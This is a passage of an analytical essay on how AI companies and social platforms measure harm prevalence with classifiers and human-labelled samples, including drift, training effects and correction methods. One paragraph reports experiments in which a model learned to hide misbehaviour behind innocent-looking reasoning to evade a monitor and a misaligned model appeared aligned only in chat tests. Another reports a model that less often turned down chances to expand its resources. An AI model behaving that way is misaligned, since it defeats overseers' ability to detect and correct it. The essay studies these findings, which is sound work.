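In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the API, and point out that its closure will make the problem permanent. The API will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old text or score new text. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can at least keep studying how the API behaved.

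General language models can also change while keeping the same name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. In *ChatLog* (2023), ChatGPT's F1 score for identifying emotions in text rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% in September. Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested a model twice, two months apart, through the same developer interface and under the same name, and its behaviour in long conversations with simulated users completely reversed.

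Researchers can avoid unannounced changes by requesting a fixed version of a model, but only until the provider retires it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which named the clusters in the original Clio pipeline, was released in June 2024 and retired in October 2025. An AI company can keep using its own old models internally, so retirement is a bigger obstacle for outsiders who want to repeat its measurements.

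Replacing one good model with another can change a figure greatly. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* compared three leading models' ratings of how exposed work tasks are to AI, using the same instructions for each. The average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57%. Exposure to AI is a vaguer idea than suicidal intent, so harm classifiers may well differ less, but even a much smaller gap would be larger than most of the trends a company might want to report. Small changes in a prompt's wording may also make a model's labels hard to reproduce, as Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) warn in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*.

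A revised definition can change the rate even if the classifier follows both versions perfectly. If OpenAI also counted implicit indicators in its 0.15% figure for suicidal planning or intent, the figure would rise without any change in its users. OpenAI said in its October 2025 post that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools change.

### Changes in who is talking and about what

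A frozen classifier's error rates can change when the mix of conversations changes, because they are averages over many kinds of conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations about fiction and 0.01% of all other harmless conversations. If fiction makes up 2% of conversations, the overall false positive rate is about 0.05%. If fiction's share grows to 4%, the rate rises to about 0.09%. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of them, the measured rate of harm would rise by 28% only because more conversations were about fiction.

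In their disempowerment study, Sharma and colleagues examined whether disempowerment potential had become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with the feedback button, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They sampled from each month and applied the same models and prompts to every period, so a change in the classifier or definition could not have caused any trend.

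The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actualised disempowerment also increased in the summer, then declined at the end of the period.

A shift in topics explains at most part of the rise. The six topics with the highest rates became more common, but the rates within those topics rose too. This comparison can't rule out a change in the kinds of conversation within a topic. For example, more of the conversations about relationships could be about break-ups and fewer about birthday presents.

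A change in who gives feedback is harder to rule out. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer people may press the button to complain about basic failures, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, of which 4,000 are complaints about basic failures and 300 others have disempowerment potential, a measured rate of 3%. If a better model halves the number of complaints, the total falls to 8,000 and the rate rises to 3.75%, even though there are still 300 conversations with disempowerment potential.

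User vulnerability also rose substantially in the data. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives became so much harder in a year. They think users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to give feedback. The overall rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and the new models alone would probably have caused a more sudden change.

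Even with a single classifier, error rates may have changed during the year, because the conversations involved different versions of Claude. If Claude Opus 4.5 shares more errors with recent versions than with older ones, it would miss more of the recent failures, and the true rise would be steeper than the measured one. If recent conversations were longer and gave the classifier more chances to flag something by mistake, the true rise would be smaller. The study's 50 human-labelled conversations are far too few to compare error rates between periods. The trend is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak evidence that Claude's users in general were at greater risk by the end of 2025.

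### Training the model on the classifier's definitions

Companies that measure a harm usually try to reduce it too, often with the same definitions. OpenAI writes that its taxonomies help it both teach the model how to respond and track the model's performance. It makes sense to judge a model by the standard it was trained to meet, but training may remove failures much faster when the classifier recognises them than when it misses them.

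The earlier example of a classifier that catches 95% of easy failures and 30% of hard ones illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose an assistant produces 5,000 failures of each kind, and training removes 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Before training | After training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 5,000 | 500 | 90% |
| Hard failures | 5,000 | 4,500 | 10% |
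| All failures | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Failures flagged | 6,250 | 1,825 | 71% |

The assistant has improved a lot, but less than the company would report. The classifier still detects the same share of each kind of failure, but its overall recall has fallen from 62.5% to 36.5% because most of the remaining failures are hard to detect. If the company used the old recall to correct the classifier's new count, it would estimate 2,920 failures when there were actually 5,000.

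Training can also turn failures that are easy for the classifier to detect into hard ones. For example, an assistant might learn to add a crisis line number to a reply that still encourages a delusion. If 2,000 of the 4,500 easy failures that training seemed to remove had actually become hard ones, the number of failures would have fallen by 30%, but the measured number would have fallen by 61%.

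Kaplan describes two experiments with similar results. In one, Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training whenever a monitor that read its reasoning caught it misbehaving. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. In the other, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. It then looked aligned in chat tests but remained misaligned when it carried out tasks as an agent. OpenAI's situation differs from the first experiment, since OpenAI didn't say in its October post that it rewarded the model for passing its automated graders. The situation is closer to the second experiment, in which the training resembled the test.

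The classifier can also influence a model through the model's training data. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective API to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. If a developer does both, Perspective API's errors can make the model look better than it is. For instance, if it doesn't flag a veiled insult, the insult stays in the training text, and Perspective API then misses it again in the model's output.

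### OpenAI's reported improvements

OpenAI's October 2025 post gives three kinds of evidence that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses. The table shows the post's automated test scores as falls in the failure rate to make them easier to compare with the other figures.

| | Live conversations | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o |
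| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% fewer | 89% fewer (score rose from 27% to 92%) | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 61% fewer (77% to 91%) | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 94% fewer (50% to 97%) | 42% fewer |

The clinicians found smaller improvements in all three areas, but they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had reported that the August version gave over 25% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that applied to the same kinds of conversation, a further fall of 65% would leave about 26% of GPT-4o's failures (0.75 × 0.35), a total fall of 74%. The clinicians found a fall of 39%, so using the same baseline would widen the gap.

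One would expect this gap if OpenAI had trained the model towards its own measure, but the clinicians' disagreements could also explain much of it. Their level of agreement implied that each of them was wrong about 13% to 18% of the time, under the simple assumptions used earlier. Suppose GPT-4o really failed in 40% of the difficult conversations and the new model in 14%, a fall of 65%. Clinicians who misjudged 15% of good responses and 15% of bad ones would record failure rates of 43% and 25%, a fall of only 42%. The clinicians' figures may therefore understate the improvement, even if OpenAI's automated figures overstate it.

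The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement for another reason. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company built these tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would score better on such a test than the old model did. This effect is unlikely to explain all of a jump as large as the one from 27% to 92%, but it could explain part of it.

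Kirgis and colleagues provide an outside check. They had another model, Kimi K2, play users with conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscientific ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. Two research assistants graded every reply for negative behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and positive ones, such as challenging the user or suggesting outside help. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behaviour per turn as GPT-5. The graders didn't use OpenAI's taxonomies, so this is good evidence of a real improvement. But GPT-5 was only slightly better on positive behaviours, and the study included only 14 conversations with each model in each interface.

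#### Comparing two versions at the same time

OpenAI also compares models in A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of users during the same period. If the company assigns users at random and applies one classifier to both groups, the definition and the mix of users are also the same for both. The comparison can then be wrong mainly because the models fail in different ways and the classifier recognises one model's failures more often than the other's.

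Comparing rates of a rare harm requires a very large test. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same method, distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% would take about 470,000. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests are relatively small and that the results have wide error bars.

OpenAI's live and offline results sometimes conflict. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on the offline mental health test but slightly better, with low statistical confidence, in early live measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a statistically significant decline in performance on self-harm in simulated conversations, but no increase in undesired responses in live tests. The simulations may have exaggerated a problem that rarely occurs in practice, or the live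 classifier may have missed it. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

The settings used in testing can also affect a comparison between versions of a model. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, 75% of it harmful, and tested whether it would turn down chances to expand its own resources or access. Compared with a copy trained only on correct advice, it turned them down about 30 percentage points less often when it answered directly, but only about 1 point less often when it reasoned first. A company that tested both versions with reasoning switched on would have found almost no change. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because most people use ChatGPT that way.

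### Ways to keep figures comparable

Companies can freeze the classifier by keeping the same model version, prompt and settings. They can then run what Kaplan calls a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. For a prevalence figure, they could measure two random samples of conversations from the same week. The difference between the results shows how much variation to expect when nothing has changed.

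A classifier that is never updated gets worse as language changes. If teenagers adopt a new word for self-harm that it doesn't recognise, self-harm will appear to decline. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw needed to update Perspective API to keep up with new slurs and coded language, but object that it did so without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes.

When a company replaces its classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while. This comparison needs no human labels and can reveal small differences between them. In the example at the start of this section, the old version would flag about 1,400 of a million conversations and the new one about 1,900.

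The company still has to decide how to join the two series. It could multiply the new figures by 1,400/1,900 or subtract 500 flags per million. The two methods agree during the overlap but give different results if the harm then becomes more common. Suppose the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The old classifier would have flagged 0.230% of conversations. Subtracting gives the same figure, while multiplying gives 0.206%. Subtracting works here because the new version differs only in its false positives. Multiplying would be right if the versions differed only in recall and neither produced any false positives. The overlap alone doesn't show which error rates differ, so the company would need people to label some of the conversations on which the two versions disagree.

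Rescoring old conversations with the new classifier avoids this choice. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that leaderboards keep a control set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the control set's scores have changed. For its offline tests, OpenAI similarly publishes new scores for older models beside those of the latest one, and warns that scores from earlier documents are generally not comparable.

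Live conversations are harder to rescore because companies delete them. Kaplan advises developers to keep every reply so that they can rescore it with a better classifier later. That is easy with test questions, but keeping millions of private conversations for years would expose users to other risks. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues had to rely on rated conversations. A company could keep a small set from users who consent, although those users may differ from the rest.

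A fixed set with human labels can also show whether a new classifier is more accurate than the old one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a worked example in which agreement with human labels falls from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.58 after a model update. That drop is acceptable, but a later fall to 0.53 triggers a warning. For rare harms, such a check could easily miss an important change. If the set includes 500 harmless conversations and the false positive rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.10%, the expected number of false flags rises only from 0.25 to 0.5. A fixed set also can't reveal problems with new topics or kinds of failure, because it contains no examples of them.

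Fresh human labels can reveal both. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends validating language-model judges continually, since nobody can guarantee access to a particular version. Content platforms such as Pinterest already check their classifiers for drift. Labelers' standards may also change over time, so a company should give them some old conversations mixed in with the new ones, without saying which are which.

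How much people must read to detect a change in an error rate depends on which rate changed. In the first example, the false positive rate doubles and precision falls from 64% to 47%. People would very probably detect this by reading 200 randomly chosen flags from each period. A fall in recall is much harder to detect, because people have to read unflagged conversations. In the training example, flagged failures fell by 71% but missed ones by only 15%, from 3,750 to 3,175. If these occurred among a million replies, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged replies would contain about four failures before training and three afterwards. People would have to read many thousands of replies from each period to measure the true improvement with any accuracy.

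## How content platforms measure harm with human-labelled samples

Social media companies had this measurement problem years before AI assistants became popular. They also have far more material than their staff could read, and they use classifiers to find rule violations. But for their main public estimates of harm, Facebook and YouTube had people label random samples instead of counting what the classifiers flagged.

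They estimate exposure prevalence, which is the share of all views that went to violating content:

exposure prevalence = views of violating content / views of all content.

Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The formula counts views instead of posts because some posts reach far more people than others. Suppose one hateful post gets a million views and 999 others get ten each. Deleting the 999 would remove almost all of the hateful posts but only about 1% of the views.

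### Why platforms don't count their classifiers' flags

A platform uses its enforcement classifier to remove posts or limit their spread. Posts that the classifier confidently labels as violating soon disappear, so the violating posts people still see are mostly ones it missed or classified with low confidence. If the platform used the same classifier to measure violations among the remaining views, it would find almost none, however much hate speech got through. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* supports sampling because it can reveal violating content that YouTube's systems might be missing.

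An AI company could make this mistake if it used one classifier both to redirect risky conversations to a safer model and to count the conversations that still went wrong. The count would leave out every conversation the classifier had failed to redirect.

User reports aren't a good substitute for human-labelled samples. Kantor (2020) explains in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* that people in areas with lower digital literacy may not know they can report a post, while others report posts about rival sports teams or spoilers for TV shows.

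Kantor, a product manager at Facebook, also published the company's first estimate for hate speech. Facebook sent a sample of viewed content to reviewers across different languages and regions, and estimated that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views between July and September 2020. A year later, Rosen (2021) reported a figure of about 0.05% in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*.

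### The proactive detection rate

Facebook also published a much more flattering number, the proactive detection rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines it as

proactive rate = content acted on before any user reported it / all content acted on.

For hate speech, this rate rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to about 95% in 2020 and over 97% in 2021. The formula leaves out all the hate speech that Facebook never acted on, so 97% is not the share of hate speech that Facebook caught. Rosen, then the company's head of integrity, acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

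In a 2019 internal note, a senior Facebook engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for just 2% of the views of hate speech that broke the company's rules. The note is among the documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal and described in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. In March 2021, another Facebook team put the share at 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that violated the policies on violence and incitement.

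According to the same documents, Facebook had cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made changes that reduced the number of complaints. This raised the proactive rate. An invented example with 10,000 hateful posts shows how.

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed after the classifier found them | 388 | 388 |
| Removed after a user reported them | 100 | 12 |
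| Proactive rate | 80% | 97% |
| Share of all hateful posts removed | 4.9% | 4.0% |

The classifier is no better than before, and more hate speech stays up, but the proactive rate has risen by 17 percentage points.

A Facebook spokesman, quoted in ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech*, reasonably replied that the leaked estimates counted only posts that AI had removed, and not posts that Facebook had shown to fewer people. Rosen explained that Facebook sets a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid deleting posts that describe or condemn hate speech. When its systems are less certain, they may limit a post's distribution instead.

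The 0.05% and the 3% to 5% can both be true, because hate speech can be a tiny share of all views even if Facebook removes very little of it. But neither figure can be calculated from the 97%. Facebook could only learn how much hate speech people saw by having people review posts that its systems had not acted on.

### How YouTube samples views

YouTube's version of exposure prevalence is the violative view rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024.

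When violations are this rare, a simple random sample contains very few of them. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google commissioned and paid for, describes how YouTube gets more information from the same number of labels. A classifier gives each video a risk score, and YouTube uses the scores to sort views into groups. People then label a random sample from every group, sampling the riskier groups at a higher rate. To get the overall rate, YouTube weights each group's result by its share of all views.

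Barnett illustrated the method with a hypothetical day on which people label 4,000 views. The last column follows from his figures.

| Group | Share of views | Violation rate | Views labelled | Violations expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
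| No score yet | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |
| All views | 100% | 0.20% | 4,000 | 24.4 |

A simple random sample of 4,000 views would contain about eight violations. The estimate from the grouped sample has a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need about 6,800 labels to match that. Over a quarter, daily samples of this size give a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points.

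Even the lowest-risk group needs human labels. Its violation rate is only 0.05%, but the group is so large that YouTube would understate total violating views by 20% if it assumed that videos with low scores were harmless.

The classifier's mistakes make this estimate less precise but don't bias it. If the classifier gives many violating videos low scores, people will still find some of them in the lowest-risk group, and YouTube will weight them accordingly. Barnett approved of having people label the videos because videos are hard to judge automatically and some uploaders try to evade algorithms.

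#### Mistakes by human reviewers

Human reviewers can also flag harmless cases and miss harmful ones. YouTube warns that its confidence intervals do not account for the quality of its raters, which Barnett did not assess either. YouTube's intervals, like the one that Sharma and colleagues gave, cover only random sampling error.

Still, the false positive rate can't be higher than the measured violation rate, so YouTube's reviewers wrongly flagged at most about 0.09% of harmless views in late 2024. Trained people applying a written policy to ordinary videos can evidently have a very low false positive rate, although we can't tell from this result how many violations they miss.

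Changes in how people label content can also look like changes in harm. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent rise to better training and procedures for reviewers. Policy changes have a similar effect. YouTube noted in its list of changes that its violative view rate rose slightly when it tightened its gambling rules in early 2025.

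According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company sometimes has two people label an item and a third settle any disagreement when it estimates precision. Meta also commissioned the accounting firm EY to audit its metrics. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes controls meant to ensure that the company met its management's criteria for calculating the metrics. A company can meet its own criteria and still miss something that other people would call harm, which limits what such an audit can show.

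Meta is now relying less on people to measure prevalence. It announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) then showed the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook falling from 0.10%–0.11% to 0.07%–0.08% within two quarters, and credited the fall to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. The report's overview doesn't state whether language models also labelled the samples. If similar models were used for both enforcement and labelling, shared errors could account for some of the fall.

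### The dispute over fake accounts on Twitter

In 2022, a human-labelled sample and an automated tool produced conflicting results in the dispute over Elon Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter. Twitter had long reported that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable" daily active users, meaning those it could show advertisements to. After agreeing to buy the company, Musk tried to withdraw, arguing in part that this figure was far too low.

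Twitter used human reviewers to produce its estimate. Its chief executive, Parag Agrawal, said in May 2022 that they examined a random sample of accounts counted as daily users, and that more than one person reviewed each account. They checked about 100 accounts a day, or roughly 9,000 a quarter, using the accounts' posts and private information such as phone numbers and internet addresses.

Musk's side used Botometer, a tool developed at Indiana University that scores how much an account behaves like a bot. In a counterclaim filed that summer, his side estimated that a third of "visible" accounts and at least 10% of monetizable daily users were false or spam. Twitter replied that the tool applied a different standard and had earlier rated Musk's own account as highly likely to be a bot.

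The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. Checking 100 accounts a day can therefore be enough even on a platform with over 200 million daily users, though critics mocked the idea. Over 90 days, that gives a sample of 9,000 accounts. With a true share of 5%, the margin of error is about 0.45 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference between 5% and 10%.

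The two sides were measuring different things. Musk's figure of a third covered only visibly active accounts, while many of Twitter's daily users only read. Not every automated account is spam, and some spam accounts are run by people. Botometer gives each account a score, so the number of bots depends on where the analyst sets the cut-off. Automated estimates also differed. At a hearing in September, Twitter's lawyers said that two data firms working for Musk had put the share of fake accounts at 11% and 5.3%.

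Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before a court could decide who was right. Twitter's method was better suited to its claim, because its reviewers examined a random sample of the relevant accounts and had more evidence about each one. But Twitter employed the reviewers and wrote the definition of spam, and outsiders couldn't repeat the work without the private data. AI companies' harm figures have the same weakness, and adding human labels would not remove it unless someone independent could examine the labels.

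### Pinterest's system

Pinterest still uses a random sample, but a language model now does most of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues describe a system that had run daily for more than a year. It produces between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for each of the three policy areas they report.

First, the system draws a sample of the posts that people saw that day. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to

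views × (risk score + a small constant).

The score comes from Pinterest's enforcement models. The small constant means that a post with a score of zero can still be selected. For the same number of labels, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts when it used the scores as when it selected by views alone.

The raw sample therefore contains far too many violations, so the system divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection. With the formula above, the views cancel out, and the estimate becomes a weighted average of the labels in which each post's weight is 1 / (risk score + constant). If the constant is negligible, a violating post with a score of 0.01 counts 50 times as much as one with a score of 0.5, because its chance of selection per view was 50 times lower.

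Because the risk score never serves as a label, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased if the scoring model gets worse. When the model was made severely worse in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by 63%, while the average estimate moved by less than 0.3% of its value.

A language model then labels each selected post using its text and images and an expert-reviewed description of the policy. This step can introduce bias, so most of Pinterest's checks concern it. Pinterest launches a new metric only if the model meets a minimum standard on posts labelled by policy experts and its prevalence estimate is close enough to one based on the majority vote of three people.

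After the launch, people also label a random part of each daily sample. This matters because a set of expert-labelled examples can be very different from ordinary posts. On one of Pinterest's expert-labelled sets, a majority vote of three language models had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's. The reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless posts in that set, probably because many were borderline.

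Finally, Pinterest investigates unusual rises in the measured rate, because labelling errors tend to push that rate up when violations are rare. Staff label the same posts again and send those with the most influence on the estimate to policy experts. If the experts confirm that the model was at fault, Pinterest re-estimates the model's error rates, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction and recalculates the rate for the affected days.

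Checking rises in measured harm more strictly than falls may create a bias. A false rise would be corrected, but a false fall, caused for instance by new slang that the model doesn't recognise, could more easily be mistaken for progress. The daily human labels could reveal the error only if they include enough violations that the model missed.

#### What Pinterest gained

Dobi and colleagues report that labelling became about 15 times faster than with human review alone and that costs fell more than tenfold. Pinterest can now detect relative weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. By the same formula, Barnett's hypothetical sample of 4,000 human labels a day could reliably detect only a weekly change of about 40%.

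Pinterest normally publishes the model's rate uncorrected. As a rule of thumb, it corrects the rate when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 0.1%, that threshold is 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the false positive rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless posts that the model classifies without error. Daily human checks could reach that total over several months. Dobi and colleagues say they plan their validation mainly around harmless posts for this reason. They don't report the number of human labels or the absolute prevalence, which Pinterest keeps confidential.

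The human checks matter even more when a company builds further measures on the model's labels. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates prevalence in about 100 experiments a day without labelling any posts specifically for them. A cheaper model scores the posts, and the language model's existing labels show what share of posts at each score level belong to a category. The system then applies these shares to the scores of the posts shown in each experiment.

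In about 300 checks, the cheap method's 95% interval contained the language model's estimate 92% of the time. But Xu and colleagues treat the language model's labels as the truth, and they acknowledge that both methods share any errors in those labels, so the checks could not have detected such errors.

One experiment also suggests that a company risks overstating a filter's effect if it measures that effect with the scores the filter uses. Pinterest hid posts that scored above a threshold for either of two categories. Prevalence fell by 19% for the first category and 24% for the second when measured with the language model, and by 27% and 36% when measured with the score-based method, which used the same scores as the filter. The differences could be due to chance, but one would expect them if some of the hidden posts were replaced by others in the same category that the scoring model had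 failed to recognise.

### Correcting many automatic labels with a few human ones

A company can combine a large number of classifier labels with a small human-labelled sample without estimating recall or the false positive rate at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a prevalence, it takes the form

estimate = average classifier label on all the data + average of (human label − classifier label) on the sample,

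where a label is 1 if the harm is present and 0 if it isn't. The second term estimates how far the classifier's rate is from the rate that people would have found.

Suppose a classifier labels a million conversations and finds excessive flattery in 12.0% of them. People then label a random 1,000 of the same conversations.

| | Person: flattery | Person: no flattery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: flattery | 82 | 36 | 118 |
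| Classifier: no flattery | 10 | 872 | 882 |
| Total | 92 | 908 | 1,000 |

In the sample, people found flattery in 9.2% of conversations and the classifier flagged it in 11.8%, a difference of −2.6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12.0% − 2.6% = 9.4%.

Its variance is approximately

variance of the classifier labels / N + variance of the differences / n,

where N is the number of conversations that the classifier labelled and n the number that people labelled. The first term is 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000,000, which is negligible. The difference is 1 or −1 in the 46 conversations where the person and the classifier disagreed and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.046 − 0.026², or about 0.045. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.67 points and a 95% interval of 8.1% to 10.7%.

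With the classifier alone, the company would have reported 12.0% with a margin of error of less than 0.1 points, an interval that almost certainly excludes the true rate. With the human labels alone, the margin would have been 1.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the combined estimate. Matching that smaller margin without the classifier would have required about 1,840 human labels, so using the classifier reduced the number needed by about 840.

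The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or its errors vary by topic, but people must label a random sample of the same data. The method assumes their labels are correct. If the sample came from conversations that users had rated with a feedback button, the correction would apply only to those conversations.

Companies often want to read some kinds of conversation more often than others. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) provides a related method called design-based supervised learning, which allows this if the company knows each conversation's chance of selection. Each conversation that people read gets an adjusted label:

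adjusted label = classifier label + (human label − classifier label) / chance of selection.

Conversations that nobody reads keep the classifier's label. If people read one in 100 unflagged conversations and find a harmful one, its adjusted label is 0 + 1/0.01 = 100, because it represents about 100 similar conversations, nearly all of them unread. Researchers can then use the adjusted labels in a regression, for example to test whether flattery is more common in conversations about relationships. The adjustment protects against the false differences between groups that uncorrected labels often produce.

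#### How many labels a rare harm requires

These methods help less when the harm is rare. If a harm affects 0.1% of conversations, the classifier from the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, mislabels about 0.11% of all conversations, so its mistakes are slightly more common than the harm. The differences between human and classifier labels therefore vary more than the human labels do, which makes the original prediction-powered estimate less precise than one that uses only the human labels.

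Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic solved this problem later in 2023 with a version called PPI++, which gives the classifier's labels less weight when they are less informative. For a rare harm, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by roughly recall × precision, which in this example is 0.9 × 0.47, or about 43%.

The table shows how many conversations people would have to label to estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points. These counts apply when the classifier has labelled so many conversations that only the human-labelled sample limits precision.

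| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random sample without a classifier | About 96,000 |
| Original prediction-powered estimate | About 105,000 |
| PPI++ | About 55,000 |
| PPI++ with a classifier of 90% precision | About 18,000 |
| Reading flagged conversations far more often than others | About 11,500 |

The last row applies the idea behind YouTube's groups to the original classifier, with people reading about 1,000 flagged conversations and 10,500 unflagged ones. This requires far less reading than the other options, but its margin of error is only approximate because the unflagged sample would contain about one harmful conversation on average, and each one found would raise the estimate by about a tenth. A company could do better with risk scores than with yes-or-no flags, because people could concentrate on conversations that nearly received a flag.

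Smaller samples can still rule out large errors. If people read 3,000 random conversations and find no harmful ones, the true rate is very probably below 0.1%, regardless of the classifier's estimate.

### What the EU requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online services that moderate content to publish regular reports on their use of automated tools, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires the largest platforms and search engines to break these indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal that a classifier works well in English but badly in Maltese.

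The article doesn't define the rate of error, and the figure depends heavily on which definition is used. Meta reported that less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram was removed by mistake in late 2025. It also reported that its enforcement precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026, which means that about 8% or 9% of its actions were mistakes. Both figures may well be correct, because the first divides the mistakes by everything that people posted and the second divides them by the content that Meta acted on. A third possible error rate is the share of violations that the tools miss. In 2021, Facebook's own staff estimated that this share was at least 95% for hate speech, measured by views.

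The requirement also doesn't cover prevalence estimates. It applies to tools that detect or act on illegal content and violations of a service's rules. A classifier that only counts users with signs of suicidal intent probably falls outside it, because expressing distress isn't illegal and usually doesn't break the rules. An AI company could therefore comply with Article 15 and still publish a prevalence figure without an error rate.

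### How far the comparison applies to chats

The platforms' experience weakens the argument that AI companies have too many conversations for human review. A platform that samples 4,000 views a day collects nearly 1.5 million human labels a year. The cheapest design above needs 11,500 conversations, which one person could read in about 14 working weeks at three minutes each. Long conversations would take more time, and clinicians cost more than content reviewers, but the expense would be small for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

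Privacy is a much bigger difference. Most posts that reviewers label were written for an audience, while people tell an assistant things they may not have told anyone else. A random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless private conversations from users who have given the company no particular reason to read them.

Platforms also have an easier question to answer, because their reviewers can see both the post and the written policy it might break. The same methods would work well for counting an AI assistant's replies that break its company's rules. Emotional dependence is harder to measure, because human reviewers can correct a classifier only using what they see in the transcript.

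The person at risk is also different. Platforms are mostly concerned about people who see a violating post, so a count of views measures exposure to a possible cause of harm. In OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning, the person at risk is the one writing, so the figure is closer to a count of people who show signs of distress, some of whom may have been distressed before they used the chatbot.

Weighting by views is also less useful for chats, which usually have only one reader. An AI company has to choose whether to count messages, conversations or users, and its human-labelled sample has to match. To correct an estimate of the share of users at risk in a week, reviewers would have to take a random sample of users and read each person's conversations from the whole week, which takes longer and reveals far more about each person than reading a single chat.

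## Checking a classifier when staff may not read conversations

All the corrections in the previous section require people to read some of the measured conversations, which AI companies sometimes rule out. Phang and colleagues never read the ordinary ChatGPT conversations they classified, and OpenAI described their analysis as automated and "without human involvement in order to ensure user privacy". Anthropic built Clio for much the same reason.

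### The case for keeping people out

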